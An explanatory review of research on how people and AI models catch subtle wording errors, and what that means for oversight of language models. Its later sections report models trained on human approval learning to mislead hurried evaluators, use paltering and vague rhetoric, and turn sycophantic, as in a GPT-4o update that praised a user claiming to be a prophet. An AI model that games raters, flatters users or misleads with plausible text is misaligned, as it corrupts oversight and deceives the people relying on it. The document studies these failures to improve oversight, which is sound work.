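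The team then used embeddings to choose the ten most similar notes from a training set as examples. This cut false alarms by about 15% and raised detection of the wrong sentence by 5 to 10%. Random examples mostly made the models more likely to flag notes as wrong, whereas similar ones seem to have made them better at telling wrong notes from correct ones. Embeddings suit this task because they are good at finding notes on the same subject, even though they can't show which note is right.

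The newest model in these medical tests is GPT-5, from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are a poor guide to the limits of current systems. However, somewhat newer models also made many mistakes when checking definitions of software terms.

### Reviewing a paper and looking for errors

A model asked for a general review may not look for errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* gave two models 55 machine-learning papers with 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when the prompt only asked for a review, and 22.2% when it also told them to check numbers and claims against the rest of the paper.

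The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, differed in what they found with the simple prompt:

- Pixtral found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08. Qwen found 17 to 28%.
- Pixtral found 20 to 36% of the numbers that conflicted with the results. Qwen found 1 to 3%.
- Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables showed the opposite.

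Of these errors, reversed trends are the most like a misleading word, because the false sentence is normal English and a reader has to compare it with a table to see the problem.

The models found fewer errors when they were given the papers' figures. When they received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures. The models also scored papers between 7 and 8 out of 10 on average, whether or not human reviewers had liked them, so a favourable review from these models is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

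Both models are older than the current frontier models. Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. A person rechecked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 92%, so bad judging is unlikely to explain the low detection rates.

### Errors that human reviewers let through

Models have also found errors in documents that experts had already reviewed and published. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 German-language guidelines for treating cancer and blood diseases, all updated in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each guideline and listed suspected errors, OpenAI's o4-mini-high checked the list, and the researchers verified what remained.

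The models found a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline, including misspelled names of diseases and chemotherapy regimens. They also found content errors in most of the guidelines. One was in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The wrong formula could classify a high-risk patient as low-risk and change the first treatment. Other errors included inexact definitions of cancer stages and a treatment described as "off-label" although regulators had since approved that use.

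A specialist can easily miss an error in a formula. Doctors who know the Sokal score, for example, probably recognise the formula by its general form and calculate the result with a program, so they have little reason to check each coefficient.

The check cost less than $0.50 per guideline, plus 10 to 15 minutes of human work, so it's worth doing even if it finds only some of the errors. But Knauer and colleagues didn't search the guidelines independently for errors that the models had missed, so the detection rate is unknown. Finding 16.5 language errors in a guideline would be a rate of about 92% if it contained 18, but only about 21% if it contained 80.

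This success is compatible with the poor results on machine-learning papers, because a model can miss most of the errors in a document and still find several that every human reader missed. The instructions also differed, since Knauer and colleagues explicitly told the models to look for errors. When they asked the same models to draft a guideline update, o4-mini-high got only 16 of 26 trial results right and invented 12 studies. The models also copied an invalid trial number from a published paper without flagging it.

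### Do models fall for the Moses illusion?

Early chatbots did very badly on Moses questions. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT trivia questions in January 2023 and told it to say "wrong" if a question contained an error. Snoopy is a dog, but one question asked which famous comic strip features him as a black and white cat, and another version called him a mouse.

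ChatGPT reported 13% of the closely related wrong words and 17% of the more distant ones. It raised almost no false alarms, so its threshold for reporting an error seems to have been very high. The difference between close and distant words resembles the human pattern, but it was no longer significant once the team removed questions that earlier research papers had used as examples. Vicuna, a smaller open model, reported only about 2% of each kind.

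These results are nearly four years old, so they are weak evidence about current models. They also don't show that ChatGPT missed the errors for the same reason people do, since a model trained to be helpful may answer the question the user probably meant to ask.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer that a model can correct when asked the same question differently, without any added hints. As with people, the knowledge is available but the wording of the question fails to bring it out.

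The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. About 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions by this definition. Another 36% were confabulations, where the model kept giving confident wrong answers however the team asked. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, confabulations fell to 4%, and in most of the other cases the models expressed uncertainty at least once.

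This suggests an easy check, which is to ask the same question in several ways and look for disagreement. But choosing the most common answer often wouldn't correct the error. On a typical question of this kind, the models were right for only 13 to 17% of the rephrasings, so wrong answers would easily outnumber right ones. Disagreement is more useful as a reason to consult the source.

The experiment supports only part of the comparison with the Moses illusion, that a model can have the right fact available and fail to use it. It didn't test whether models notice a wrong word in a text, and both models are small.

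### Noticing an odd word in one's own text

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested whether models react when someone changes their output while they are writing it. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Each of 19 open-weight models went through 10,100 trials.

Depending on the model, 1 to 46% of the replies included a comment that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% described it as a substitution. The comments usually gave a false explanation, such as a typing error by the user or a joke by the model. Most replies became repetitive or incoherent, although 12 to 48% still contained the right answer.

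Swapping a word affected the models' probabilities more reliably than their comments. Cetoli measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a word the model gave probability p. After a swap, the average surprisal of the next eight words rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54, so the words' typical probability fell by 6 to 42%. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, commented on the odd word in only 13% of its replies.

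A program that monitors these probabilities might therefore catch a disturbance that the reply doesn't mention. It would probably work much less well for subtle semantic errors, because a misleading synonym is usually a word to which the model gave a high probability, whereas "the scarf capital of Australia" is improbable in almost any context. Cetoli also didn't test the largest models or ask any model to look for errors, so the results don't show how well models would do as reviewers.

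### When two models miss the same error

A second model helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose each of two models misses a third of the errors. If they miss them independently, only a ninth of the errors get past both (1/3 × 1/3), but if they miss the same ones, a third still do.

The difficulty levels in *MedHallu* suggest that different models do make many of the same mistakes. Its three screening models came from three companies: OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Roughly equal numbers of the false answers fooled one, two and all three models, with slightly more in the last group. If each model had been fooled independently and with the same probability p, equal numbers for one and two would mean

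3p(1 − p)² = 3p²(1 − p), so p = 1/2.

Of the false answers that fooled at least one model, the share that fooled all three would then be (1/8) ÷ (7/8), or one in seven. The actual share was more than one in three. The calculation is rough because the "easy" group also includes some answers that fooled no model but were the best available. Still, some false answers seem to convince models in general. This fits the tendency of different models to name the same limitations when they review a research paper.

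Some evidence suggests that different models miss different errors. Ma and colleagues found no type of medical error that was difficult for every model. In the machine-learning papers, Pixtral found many of the wrong numbers that Qwen missed, so the two together would have found more than Qwen did alone. But neither model detected the reversed trends, and a third model of the same kind might not have either.

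Models that judge other models' text can also favour text from their own model family. Cetoli cites research showing this bias, and therefore used a majority vote of three judges from different families. The vote reduces the bias, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three judges share.

### Calculations and formal proofs

Recalculating a figure, such as the average salary, requires no judgment about wording. A proof checker such as Lean also avoids that judgment. It takes a mathematical statement and its proof, written in a formal language, and tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, however long or strange the argument is. Nobody needs to read the proof for plausible but invalid steps.

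A proof checker tests a formal statement, but people usually rely on a sentence in ordinary language, so a person or model has to translate between them. Suppose a model translates "the average salary is 40,000" into a formal statement that the median salary is 40,000. If the median is 40,000 but the mean is not, the checker will accept a proof of the formal statement, and the false sentence will appear to be proven.

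The same can happen in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translation replaces "primes" with "odd numbers", the statement becomes trivial, because any such number n is 1 + (n − 1). The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

An impossible condition can also make a statement trivially true. For example, one can prove that every even prime greater than 2 ends in 7, because no such primes exist. A mistaken assumption in a long formal statement can have the same effect and be much less obvious.

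Symbols can also have local meanings, like the defined terms in a contract. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way may misunderstand a theorem that uses it.

Outside mathematics, translation is often the hardest part. If a model turns a permission into a duty, as one did with the rule about closing complaints, a program can apply the mistranslated rule without logical error and still give the wrong advice.

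Formal checking greatly reduces the amount of text a person has to verify. A proof may run to thousands of lines while its statement takes up five. But an expert still has to compare those five lines with the original claim, and a wrong term that fits the context is as easy to miss there as anywhere else.

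## What helps a reviewer notice these errors?

The aids with the best evidence give reviewers something to compare a draft with, such as the source text or a translation back into their own language. Aids that flag passages as doubtful have had mixed results because they flag many correct passages and miss some wrong ones. Most of the evidence concerns translation errors, wrong answers and missing information, and few experiments have tested any aid on misleading synonyms.

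### Links from claims to passages

Readers miss a wrong word partly because they check the sentence against a loose memory of the facts. Linking each claim to its source passage lets them compare the wording directly. If "the average salary is 40,000" links to the line that gives the median, the reader can see the mismatch.

A link to a source helps only if the reader opens it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people often didn't open the links. More people looked at the evidence when it appeared on the page, for example in a drop-down panel. In research by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still trusted some wrong ones.

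*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim's research. But sources can also persuade people who don't read them. The physicians who consulted a language model gave up their own right answers far more often when the model's wrong advice came with a citation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise concludes that citations and fluent writing can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

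Linking claims more closely to their source may not solve this. *HoT* (2025) has a model highlight the key facts in a question, then highlight the same facts where its answer uses them. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The highlights made checking faster, but when an answer was wrong, they tended to make students believe it was right. A model can highlight a fact from the source and still use it incorrectly. In the payroll summary, highlighting both mentions of 40,000 might make "average" look well supported.

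### Marked changes

When a model edits a text, a program can compare the two versions and mark every difference. This helps with errors that readers miss because they remember only roughly what the original said. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* describes experiments in which readers could miss a change from "hat" to "cap" moments after reading the original. Similarly, someone who rereads an edited payroll report may remember only that 40,000 was a typical salary, which fits both "median" and "average".

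The program compares letters, so it marks "average" however close the two meanings are, and it shows the deleted word next to the new one. The reviewer then asks whether "average" means the same as "median", instead of whether it fits the sentence, which it does. Like the preliminary question about Moses and the sea, this comparison makes the reader think about how the two words differ.

*Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an editor that shows deleted text in red and new text in green and lets the writer accept or dismiss each edit. If the model classifies an edit as adding new information, InkSync warns the writer and suggests web searches to check it. Auditors can later use a separate view that highlights everything the model wrote, with new information in yellow and the rest in grey.

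The InkSync paper reports a manual check of 200 edits, which agreed with 97.5% of the model's labels for new information. That is a good result for added facts, but the model may mistake a misleading synonym for a rewording. It could label the change from "median" to "average" as adding nothing new, and the auditor would then see the change in grey, as if it were harmless.

The reviewer's workload depends mainly on the number of changes. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) compares edits that models and human editors made to remove bias from Wikipedia articles. In one case, the human deleted a single word, "unfortunately", while the models made many other changes as well. If a model makes 60 changes and the reviewer needs 5 seconds for each, the review takes 5 minutes, even if only one change matters. The editing tool InkSync has a button that accepts all the edits from a chat request at once, which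 saves time but leaves the edits unchecked.

Marking changes can't help with a summary, because almost every word is new. Even for edited text, the argument for marking them relies on the older memory experiments and on how the method works, because InkSync's published tests don't measure how many swapped words people catch with and without the marks.

### Back-translation and quality scores

Someone who can't read a translation can have a program translate it back and compare the result with the original. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, each with a Google translation into Chinese, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first did this without help. Then 35 of them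 repeated the task with a back-translation, and 30 with a label from a program that estimates translation quality.

Physicians gained points for each right decision and lost points for each wrong one, in proportion to their confidence. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 out of a possible 100 with the quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

The result was the opposite for dangerous errors. Mehandru and colleagues list six examples of translations with at least a moderate clinical risk. Physicians rejected these in 71 to 97% of cases with back-translation, but in only 23 to 80% with the quality labels. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", 91% rejected the faulty translation when they had the back-translation and 37% when they had the quality label.

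The program's labels were often misleading. Of the nine translations in the test with at least a moderate risk, the program labelled seven as keeping all or most of the original meaning. Like word overlap, a score for the whole sentence barely changes when one word is wrong.

Back-translation led to false alarms. Physicians who used it did worse on the good translations than those with quality labels, so part of their success with dangerous errors may come from greater suspicion. A mistake in the back-translation can make a sound translation look wrong. It can also hide an error by restoring the right English word, which may be why only 31% rejected a faulty warning about painkillers. Physicians had more confidence in the quality labels (2.6 out of 5, against 1.6 for the translation tool), although those who used the labels caught fewer dangerous errors.

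*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four aids on 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Participants decided whether each of 20 translations about COVID-19, half of which needed correction, was safe to share, first without help and then with one of the aids. One aid, a question table, listed questions about the English original alongside answers from the original and from the back-translation, and used colour to show where the answers differed.

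| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment by a model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

All the aids except highlighting improved decisions significantly. The two that let people compare meanings misled them less often than the two that gave a verdict. But a question table can expose a wrong word only if one of its questions depends on that word, and translations had fewer than three questions on average. Most participants were still better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

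The highlights were on Spanish words that the participants couldn't read, so the poor result isn't a fair test of highlighting in general.

### Highlighted words

Highlighting is meant to draw attention to words that a reader would otherwise pass over. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested it with professional translators. In the main experiment, 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers, missing negations and wrong acronyms.

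| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Edits that earlier translators agreed on | 65% | 63% |
| The translation model's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| A program trained on errors marked by people | 62% | 60% |

Translators fixed 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors when possible errors were highlighted. But even when every planted error had a highlight, they left 40% uncorrected. One likely reason is that most highlights were on acceptable text. Translators edited only 20 to 25% of the text highlighted based on the model's own uncertainty, and some said they learned to ignore the highlights.

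Sarti and colleagues found that highlights didn't consistently save translators time. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly with them than without, some taking twice as long, while on social media posts two thirds worked faster. Most also said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on planted errors suggest the highlights did help.

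The effect of highlights on unmarked errors is less clear. The trained program left three of the planted errors unmarked in both languages. Translators who used its highlights fixed an average of 36% of these, compared with 39% for translators without highlights, so there was no general sign that highlights made translators neglect unmarked errors. But the results varied a lot between errors. All six translators without highlights removed an unjustified addition, while only three of the six with the program's highlights did. With three errors and six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

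Unmarked errors are a concern because methods based on a model's uncertainty miss the errors it makes with confidence. One common formula defines a word's uncertainty as 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. In the toy example of the payroll summary at temperature 1, the wrong word "average" has an uncertainty of 82.5% if the model has seen the line with "median", but only 37.1% if it hasn't. A program that highlights words above 50% would mark the error in the first case but not in the second.

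*SpanUQ* (2026) reports the same problem in methods that compare repeated answers, which show the least uncertainty when a model keeps making the same false claim. It warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified its answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that highlighting each word's uncertainty made people agree with a language model more often. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight hard medical questions with help from the model, which was wrong on half of them. Those who saw the highlighting agreed with the model on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty. Their accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 65.7%, and they took about as long to answer.

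Another group saw the uncertainty of each step in the model's reasoning. They agreed with the model no more often than people without this aid, but they opened its links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the others, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed display gave people enough information to judge the answer without outside sources. That saves effort, but someone who checks an answer using only this display can't discover an error that it doesn't mark as uncertain.

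Highlighting uncertain text has had different effects in other tasks. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more right ones. In an estimation task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), fewer people adopted the model's number outright when they saw highlights. The paper warns that such results may not carry over to other tasks. Neither that experiment nor the one on medical questions tested experts who were editing a draft.

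### Critiques written by models

A critique explains what may be wrong with a passage, so it can supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks or hasn't thought to use. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) showed that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. Some of the flaws were unintentional, and others had been planted to mislead the reader.

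Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also raised trivial objections and reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to remove its false alarms.

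A critique is less useful to a reviewer who can't judge it. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, written assessments, which are a kind of critique, led participants to change more right decisions to wrong ones than any other aid did. Participants still rated the assessments just as helpful as back-translation and the question table.

*CARE* (2026) tested model-written flags on three clinicians who were also its co-authors. They checked medical summaries for important source sentences that had been left out. Without flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinicians' findings and the flags together covered 79.0%. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from the flags themselves. The clinicians spent about the same time per sentence with and without flags.

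The flags might not have improved the final summaries by as much. The clinicians independently marked only 52.2% of the sentences that the program flagged, and the study neither recorded whether they accepted each flag nor scored the summaries they edited. Omissions also differ from wrong words, because a flag for missing text points to a source sentence that the reviewer can read.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a larger study in ordinary primary care, describes AI Consult, which comments on clinicians' own decisions during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of cases where the final signal for the diagnosis was red and in 20.5% of cases where it was green. So the signal is informative, but reviewers found no diagnostic error in more than half of the red cases, and a clinician who stopped checking after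 a green signal would miss many errors.

These trials are evidence that critiques help reviewers find additional problems. They don't yet show how well an expert with a critique finds a swapped term in a polished draft.

### Teaching people where models fail

Reviewers could also learn which tasks a model tends to get wrong and check those more carefully. This is meant to counter misplaced trust, since people often assume that a model that handles hard questions won't fail on easy ones. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people about GPT-3.5's weaknesses on multiple-choice questions, but the training didn't make them more accurate when they answered with the model's help.

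Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used the same lessons but a different measure. They asked 20 people, before and after the lessons, which questions they would use the model for. Eighteen of them got better at predicting its failures. The two results are compatible because someone can know that a model will probably fail on a question without knowing the right answer. Not knowing the answer is less of a problem for a reviewer who can look it up in the source text.

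The lessons also did some harm. The accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts but fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning, apparently because participants applied lessons that didn't fit the question. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since participants saw the same questions twice and no comparison group did so without the lessons.

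Teaching reviewers where models fail is likely to become harder as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for school maths skills on which a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a reviewer taught to watch for it would have no warning about the other 88.8%.

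Reviewers might notice more subtle semantic errors if they were taught kinds of change, such as a missing qualifier or "shall" in place of "may", rather than subjects. This is only a proposal, and the closest evidence comes from the checklist in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, which helped scientists notice citation errors but led none of them to report additional wrong terms.

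### Writing first

A reviewer who writes an answer before seeing the model's draft has an independent answer to compare it with. This should reduce both automation bias and the influence any finished draft has on what its editor writes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide before they see a system's advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. Their participants used AI advice to make decisions and didn't edit documents.

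The emergency physicians in Seoul wrote their own notes before they edited the model's drafts. The study had no comparison group that edited the drafts without writing notes first, so it can't show whether writing them helped the physicians catch errors.

At the speeds measured in Seoul, writing a note and then editing a draft would take roughly 100 seconds, longer than writing the note without a model. Careful review alone can use up much of the time a draft saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts about as highly as their own work but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to check everything. Writing down only the diagnosis, the dose or the main conclusion before opening the draft would take less time, but none of these studies tested it.

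### A second reader

A second reader can catch errors that the first one missed through haste or a lapse of attention. In the dictated notes, physicians removed about half of the serious errors that the transcriptionists had left. A second reader helps less when both readers have the same blind spots. In the earlier example of reports with 100 easy and 100 subtle errors, the two readers together find 96 of the easy ones but only 36 of the subtle ones, with twice the total reading time.

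A model costs less than a second human reader, but it can give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that a person had copied from ten documents, then had a model check the data. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four unrelated passages. It missed every swap of entries between columns or between documents, and it cited page numbers in support of wrong data. A mistaken confirmation may be worse than no second check, because the first reader then has less reason to look again.

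### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors can be used to train reviewers as well as to measure their performance. An organisation could insert a few into ordinary drafts and tell reviewers immediately after each review which ones they missed. Reviewers should then catch more errors because errors would be less rare, and they would see that they can overlook a word they know to be wrong.

Planting errors remains a proposal for reviewers of model-written text. Planting only a few would leave errors rare. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain a natural error, planting errors in another 40 raises the share of faulty drafts from 1% to 5%, far below the 50% at which people in the luggage experiment missed few tools. Someone must also remove every planted error before the drafts go out.

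The feedback may matter more than the frequency. At the start of the AI Consult study, the program's first assessment was red in about 45% of visits. By the end, this had fallen to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed between 45 and 50% among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts had learned to make fewer of the mistakes the program flags. It is still untested whether reviewers would learn in the same way to find mistakes made by other people or by a model.

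## What does this mean for human oversight of language models?

People approve individual outputs before anyone relies on them, rate outputs for training models, and supply labels for measuring the models' accuracy. A missed subtle error does different damage in each job.

If a reviewer approves a payroll summary with "average" in place of "median", the error harms only the people who use that summary. The firm might budget for half its wage bill, but someone would probably notice the mistake on pay day.

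If a rater approves the same sentence during training, the training algorithm makes similar sentences more likely. The model may then write them for many other users, including some who have no way to check them.

When evaluators miss subtle errors, they overestimate a model's accuracy and can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose evaluators catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. Model A makes an obvious error in 10% of its answers, and model B makes a subtle error in 20%. The evaluators find errors in 9% of A's answers and 6% of B's, so they prefer B, even though it is wrong twice as often. If a developer releases B, users also get the kind of error they are least likely to notice.

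### How rewarding approval can favour text that looks right

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually works like this:

1. A language model writes answers to a large number of prompts.
2. People rate the answers, or choose the better of two.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
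4. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that answers with a high predicted rating become more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities in RLHF: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what the reward model predicts. Training directly raises the prediction, and it makes answers more accurate only to the extent that the prediction depends on accuracy. If raters tend to approve confident answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the language model learns to sound confident.

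A small calculation shows when this does harm. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started. With such a penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(approval rate / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table uses β = 0.25 and invented approval rates for three kinds of answer. On easy questions, the model already gives the correct answer half the time, and on hard ones it rarely does.

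| Kind of answer | Approved by raters | Easy: before | Easy: after | Hard: before | Hard: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 77.4% | 5% | 23.3% |
| Subtly wrong | 80% | 20% | 20.7% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 30% | 1.9% | 75% | 14.2% |

On easy questions, training helps a lot and removes almost all the obvious errors, but it hardly changes the number of subtle ones. As a result, raters approve 74% of the wrong answers, up from 38% before training. On hard questions, training triples the number of subtle errors, and raters then approve 72% of the answers although only 23% are correct.

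Rater approval is a fairly good training signal when the model can learn to be right, but a poor one when looking right is much easier than being right. It would be an even worse signal if raters preferred a subtle error to the truth, for example because "the drug lowers blood pressure" reads better than a sentence that limits the claim to 80 volunteers. More training would then make the error more common, even on questions the model could easily answer correctly.

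### Did training on approval make errors harder to catch?

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, and the other wrote short programs. For each question, evaluators saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For each program, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

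The 35 people who judged the answers were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The team trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two answers. For programs, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests, a check similar to the ones people had made in a pilot study.

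| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of errors can't explain the increase. Reduced effort can't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on each question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. With the first reward, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than chance.

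As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on whether their outputs were correct. This improved accuracy, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

But faulty code may explain much of the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs, including some that cut off part of the input. A model that lacks the information it needs to answer correctly can gain approval only by being persuasive, as in the hard half of the toy table.

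Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment. With a newer model and some minor fixes, the problem disappeared, though the model still learned little. Once they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved accuracy. They didn't repeat the other two versions, but found that about 35% of the programming prompts had been cut short too. They don't dispute the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

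The original figures are therefore good evidence that hurried people approve many wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes them approve more.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, a 48% increase. On a test about marketplace products, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, although these faults aren't quite subtle semantic errors, since vague wording can be true.

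Something similar happened in a widely used product. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user said they felt like a god and a prophet, the model responded with admiration.

### Wrong answers to easy and hard questions

People could limit the damage if they knew which answers to distrust. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models fail mostly on hard questions, where users would probably be more careful. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They scored each item's difficulty by how many people would be expected to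 fail it.

The larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the early models. They also gave more wrong answers, because they rarely declined to answer or wrote something unusable. Even the best models failed on some items that people find easy.

In a second study, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers at nearly every level of difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject enough of the answers to make up for the models' higher error rate on those questions.

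Anagrams are an exception because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with the scrambled ones. But checking a model's answer about which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most people takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A wrong answer is likely to be another real city near Toronto, so the reader has no reason to object.

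Most of the participants weren't experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problems persisted in 2024, but not how common they were.

Models have since become much more accurate. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, from September 2026, reports near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. But on the hardest questions, models from different companies chose the same wrong answers, so asking a second model would often have confirmed the error. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 test of twelve models for automating medical assessment, found that most were highly accurate whenever they finished the task, but that several did perfectly on one run and failed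 completely on another.

Users of current models therefore have fewer errors to catch. Neither test measured whether people catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Testing oversight on models that know more than their supervisors

Scalable oversight is meant for outputs that people can't reliably judge unaided. This makes it hard to test, because nobody can tell whether the method worked without knowing whether the outputs are right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a fundamental challenge for the field.

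*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for studying human oversight that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or their books. Experts judge the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it and stop. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

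In one possible test, people with no medical training would try to get sound medical advice from a model by asking it the same question in many ways and comparing the answers. Doctors would grade the advice. If non-experts could do this reliably on many tasks, the same method might work for experts who supervise a model that knows more than they do.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people could chat with a model as much as they liked. One group answered exam questions on specialist subjects. Another had a five-minute limit to answer questions about long stories, which was too little time to read the story.

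| Correct answers | Specialist exam questions | Questions about long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, even though the model was often wrong. They learned to ask it for quotations they could check against the story and to repeat questions in new conversations.

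The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing too well without the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

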